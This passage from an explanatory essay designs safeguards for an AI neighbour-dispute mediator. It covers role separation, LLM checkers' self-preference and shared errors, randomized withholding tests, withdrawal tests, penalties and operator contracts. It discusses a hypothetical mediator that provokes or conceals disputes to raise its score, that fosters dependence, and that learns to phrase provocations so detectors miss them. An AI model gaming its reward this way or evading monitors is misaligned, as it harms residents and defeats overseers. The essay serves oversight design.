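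They also recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. The association could keep dispute-weeks out of training and use them only to decide whether to install the finished mediator. A measure left out of training is harder to game, but an operator that tested hundreds of versions against it would again select for anything that improved the number.

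## Separate roles, independent checks and withdrawal tests

Counting dispute-weeks ranks the four mediators sensibly if the count is accurate, but a mediator that writes its own case files can make it inaccurate. The housing association also needs safeguards outside the reward. It can divide up the work, trace where disputes start, switch the mediator off to see what happens, and change how it pays the operator.

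### Dividing the work

A mediator that looks for disputes, settles them and reports the results can add to its own caseload and evaluate its own work. The association could split this into three jobs. An intake system opens a case only when a resident asks for one, and its score does not depend on the case's outcome. A settling system can message only the people involved in open cases, so it could not send the Sunday message. An outside scorer, whom the operator neither employs nor supplies, interviews a sample of households and reads a message log that neither system can edit.

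This makes the service slower and more expensive, and useful information may not pass between the systems. The intake system might have a record that a resident has complained about six different neighbours this year, which the settling system should have too. But if the two share everything, they may not be separate in practice, much as staff of the divided Minerals Management Service could still walk down the hall to their old colleagues.

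Separating the roles can also fail if the operator keeps whichever pair of systems settles the most disputes. This selection can lead the intake system to favour disputes that are easy to settle, even though its own score doesn't count settlements.

### When the checker is a copy of the mediator

Interviewing households is expensive, so an operator may offer to have a language model check the case files instead. The cheapest choice is another copy of the model that mediated. That copy may rate the mediator's work too highly and make the same mistakes.

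In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. Writing better answers would not produce this gap, because it compares different models' rankings of the same answer. Revealing which model wrote each answer made the bias slightly smaller.

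Objective criteria do not prevent the problem either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether programs passed particular tests, and a computer could verify the answers. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say wrongly that failing code had passed a test when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. This was by far the largest ratio; for seven of the other models it was between 1 and 2, and for two it was below 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, so it made few such mistakes in total.

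Other researchers have found less self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that eight of 20 models favoured their own output and nine marked it down. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of the measured effect to judges' uncertainty about the right answer, though some self-preference remained. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models grade selections of story constraints, which carry no writing style, and the preference disappeared. But telling a model that a selection was its own raised the score, whether or not this was true. An association should therefore test the checker it plans to use and remove any labels that identify the mediator's model.

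A checker can be unreliable even if it has no favourites. If the mediator's training leads it to treat the Sunday message as considerate, a copy will probably approve the message for the same reason. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

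where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

If two checkers each wrongly cleared 10% of manufactured disputes and their errors were independent, both would clear only 1%. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to judge product data for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. With those correlations, both checkers would clear 5.8% of the manufactured disputes if they came from the same family and 4.1% if they came from different families. Using different families would therefore help a little. Halving both error rates would help more, reducing the 4.1% to 1.9%.

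Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that pairing models from different families made errors less correlated, but made little consistent difference to how often both models accepted a false claim. Larger panels also have limited value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent voters. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, or better. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, so the problem may grow.

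Different models can also share a preference for model-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. There was no clear sign that models preferred their own writing, but all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. People chose them 36% of the time. A checker from any company might similarly give more weight to the mediator's fluent case note than to a resident's clumsy complaint.

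The association can catch some errors without knowing the right answers. For each case, it could separately ask the checker whether the resident mentioned the grievance first and whether the mediator did. A checker that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of contradictory claims in this way to find a minimum rate of shared error. The method doesn't detect a checker that consistently picks the wrong answer, so people still need to read some of the cases.

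### Tracing where disputes begin

Interviews can show that an estate has many disputes but may not show what started them. To test whether the mediator is responsible, the association can launch it on different estates at different times, in random order.

Suppose ten estates average 20 disputes each in April, and five of them get the mediator in May. By June, those five average 29 disputes, while the other five have risen to 26, perhaps because people have opened their windows and hear more noise. The mediator then accounts for about three of the nine extra disputes per estate in the first group. These counts should come from household interviews, not from the number of complaints.

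The association could also compare the weeks before and after the mediator contacts each household. This comparison would be misleading if the mediator sends messages when it expects a dispute, because disputes would then follow even harmless messages. Withholding some messages at random solves this problem.

Suppose ten estates have a total of 4,000 households, and software that the operator does not control withholds the Sunday message from 1,000 of them. That month, 225 of the 3,000 households that got the message start a dispute (7.5%), compared with 50 of the 1,000 that did not (5%). The message therefore caused about 75 of the 225 disputes. Chance would rarely produce such a gap. On a single estate of 400 flats, the same rates would mean 22 or 23 disputes among 300 households and five among 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

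The main drawback is that some residents wait longer for help or miss a useful message. The method can also underestimate the effect, because a message to one flat may lead neighbours who got no message to complain as well. Withholding messages from whole buildings would reduce this problem but require more estates.

Some of the 75 disputes may also be worth having. A resident who had put up with a leak for months might have needed only an invitation to speak up. Interviewers could ask a sample of residents when the trouble started and whether they were glad they had raised it. A one-month comparison would fail to detect a mediator that proposes parking agreements likely to break down after six months.

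### Switching the mediator off

Tracing can find manufactured disputes, but finding dependence requires a withdrawal test. The association randomly assigns similar estates to three groups. One never gets the mediator, one keeps it throughout, and one loses it after perhaps a year. Interviewers count disputes in all three groups over the same months.

Suppose estates that never had the mediator average 10 disputes a month, and those that still have it average 6. If disputes rise to 9 a month in the estates that lost it, the mediator was probably useful. It had kept disputes down by four a month, and a quarter of that reduction lasted after it left. If disputes rise to 13, residents have become dependent on the mediator, because they now have three more disputes a month than if they had never had it.

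Without the group that never had the mediator, the association would see only a rise of three in one case and seven in the other, and might conclude that the mediator was more valuable where the rise was larger. An operator hoping for a renewal would then gain by making residents dependent on it before the test.

Dependence alone would not be a reason to drop the mediator, since an estate with 6 disputes a month is better off than one with 10 while the service lasts. But the operator could raise its price, knowing that leaving would be painful for the association.

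One estate per group would not be enough, because monthly counts that average 10 or 13 typically vary by three or four by chance. The association would need around 20 months of data per group, for example from five estates over four months, to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if one quarrel tends to set off another. It should also count different kinds of dispute separately, because the results may differ between them. When Baumann and colleagues switched off their simulated planner, cooperation lasted in one game and collapsed in another.

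Research on drugs that reduce stomach acid offers some guidance on how long to run the test. Namikawa and Björnsson (2024), in *Rebound Acid Hypersecretion after Withdrawal of Long-Term Proton Pump Inhibitor (PPI) Treatment*, report that when people stop taking these drugs after long-term use, their acid production can rise above its level before treatment. According to *Problems Associated with Deprescribing of Proton Pump Inhibitors*, healthy volunteers who stopped taking the drugs developed more indigestion than those who had taken a placebo, but the evidence in patients with reflux disease is less clear. *Sustained efficacy following resolution of frequent heartburn* found no rebound in symptoms after a 14-day course of the drug.

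A short pilot would miss dependence on a mediator if that dependence also takes time to develop. Removing the mediator for only a month would exaggerate the dependence if it fades once people relearn how to talk to their neighbours.

### The harm of taking help away

If residents do depend on the mediator, the test will hurt them. Seven extra disputes a month on each of five estates would add up to about 140 over the four months without it.

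The association can reduce the harm by warning residents, finishing open cases first and exempting anyone who faces threats or violence. It should also decide in advance what would end the test early, such as a certain number of calls to the police. Some of these precautions make the results less informative. Residents who know that the mediator will return in September may hold their complaints until then, and a test that exempts people facing threats or violence cannot show whether those people have become dependent on it.

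Estates still waiting for the mediator can serve as the comparison group that has never had it, so nobody has to wait longer than the staggered launch already requires. The association could also study unplanned outages, which don't involve deliberately withdrawing the service from residents. But it would learn little from a two-day outage about whether people would have gone back to knocking on each other's doors.

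### How likely detection has to be

The association may want to penalise the mediator for any dispute traced to it. Suppose a settlement earns the mediator 10 points, and provoking the quarrel takes away about 3, counting the effort and the risk that the quarrel will not settle. A manufactured dispute then earns 7 points. If the mediator is caught with probability *p* and loses 50 points when caught, its expected gain is 7 − 50*p*, which is negative only if *p* is greater than 7/50, or 14%. If being caught also cancels the 7 points, the threshold falls to 7/57, or about 12%.

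A bigger penalty would deter the mediator from creating disputes even if the association caught it less often, but false alarms would also do more harm. Suppose the association wrongly blames the mediator for 5% of genuine disputes. With a penalty of 50 points, an honest mediator loses an average of 2.5 points per genuine dispute. With a penalty of 500, it loses 25, which is more than it earns by settling the dispute, so it would do better to turn residents away.

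The calculation also uses averages, whereas an operator choosing between versions looks for the highest score. If the chance of detection is 20%, each manufactured dispute loses 3 points on average, which should be a deterrent. But a version that provokes three disputes has a 51% chance (0.8³) of escaping detection completely and finishing 21 points ahead. An operator that tried ten such versions and kept the best would almost certainly pick one that had escaped detection. Testing each version on many simulated estates would help by reducing the effect of luck.

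Tracing disputes by withholding messages also makes a different penalty possible. The association could estimate that about 75 of the 225 disputes were extra, though not which ones. It could then deduct 10 points for each estimated extra dispute without having to prove that the mediator caused any particular one. The mediator would lose 750 points and gain only 525 by causing them. With these numbers, however, the true count of extra disputes could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 125.

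A more serious objection is that penalties may teach the mediator to hide what it does. After Williams and colleagues filtered their chatbot's training data, it began to manipulate more subtly in one setting. A mediator that loses points whenever a detector flags a provocative message could similarly learn to provoke people in words the detector misses. The association could then no longer rely on the detector, and the provocation would continue.

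To avoid this, it could keep at least one detector out of training and out of the choice between versions. When that detector found something, the operator would look for the cause, such as a score that rewards settlements, rather than just train the mediator to avoid the flagged wording. This gives up some deterrence but keeps a detector that people can still trust. The association should also keep the detector to itself, since an operator facing a fine has a reason to train against it.

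Counting disputes is harder to evade than searching for suspicious wording, because a politely worded provocation still raises the count. But a mediator could evade the count by causing disputes that surface only after measurement ends.

### Paying the operator

Even a well-designed mediator may belong to a company that profits from conflict. The table compares what the operators of the four mediators would earn in a year under different contracts. The outcome contracts pay £10,000 minus £5 for every week that each dispute stays open.

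| | Honest | Provoking | Preventing | Concealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 per recorded case | £5,000 | £7,500 | £3,500 | £3,000 |
| Flat fee | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| By outcome, from household interviews | £6,200 | £4,875 | £7,340 | £2,750 |
| By outcome, from the operator's records | £6,200 | £4,875 | £7,340 | £7,950 |

Payment per case rewards the operator for provoking conflicts, while the flat fee is neutral. Payment by outcome works best if the association collects the figures itself, but it gives the operator the strongest incentive to conceal problems if the association relies on the operator's records.

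But a flat fee lets the operator keep more of the money by doing less. Experiments on doctors' pay give some idea of how strongly people respond to such incentives. In *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) asked 42 medical students to choose how many services, from 0 to 10, to give each of 15 imaginary patients. One group earned a fee for each service, and the other a fixed sum per patient. Each choice also determined how much money went to a charity that paid for real cataract operations, so the students had a reason to care about the patients' benefit.

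The best treatment averaged 5 services, but students provided 6.60 on average when paid a fee for each service and 4.40 when paid a fixed sum. Patients who needed little care lost 15% of their possible benefit under fees and 7% under fixed payment. Those who needed the most care lost 6% under fees and 17% under fixed payment, though that difference could be due to chance. An operator on an estate might similarly drag out trivial quarrels if paid for each session, or neglect long feuds if paid a flat fee.

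Money was not the students' only motive. On average, they made the most profitable choice just 8% of the time, and none of them made it every time. A company under pressure from investors, or a mediator whose training rewards only profit, might show less restraint. The stakes were also small, at about €7 per student.

The experiment is better evidence about prolonging disputes than about starting them, because every student had the same patients and none could make more people ill. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues also did not test payment by outcome. A sensible contract might combine a flat fee with extra pay for cases that an independent reviewer considers difficult. That would reduce the temptation to neglect difficult cases, but the association would have to pay the reviewer.

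### What laws and professional codes require

Professional codes for human mediators already address part of the problem. The *California Rules of Court* (2026) forbid mediator fees that depend on the outcome of the mediation. The Hawaii State Judiciary notes that virtually all standards that have considered such fees ban them, including the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution.

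A drafter's note in the *Draft Revised Maryland Standards of Conduct for Mediators* gives "higher settlement rates" and "increased fees" as examples of a mediator's personal interests. The drafters thus saw settlement rates as a possible conflict of interest, and a developer might use the same measure as a training target.

These bans concern the fee, so they do not clearly cover a score that an operator uses in training. They also allow a fixed charge per case, which gives the operator a reason to want more cases. And they may make it harder to pay by outcome, even when the aim is fewer disputes across the estate. The concern behind them is reasonable, because a mediator that earns more when people settle may press them to accept bad terms. An association could avoid the difficulty by paying a flat fee and using interviews and withdrawal tests only to decide whether to renew the contract.

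The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring some of these safeguards. Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk AI that helps alternative dispute resolution bodies establish facts and apply the law to them. This could cover a system that rules on cases, but probably not one that only helps neighbours talk. Providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging and human oversight, and monitor the systems after release. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

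Logs would help an association trace disputes, and human oversight might catch some bad settlements. But the Act does not specifically require an operator to separate finding disputes from settling them, withhold messages at random or run a withdrawal test. An association that wants these safeguards will have to write them into its contract.
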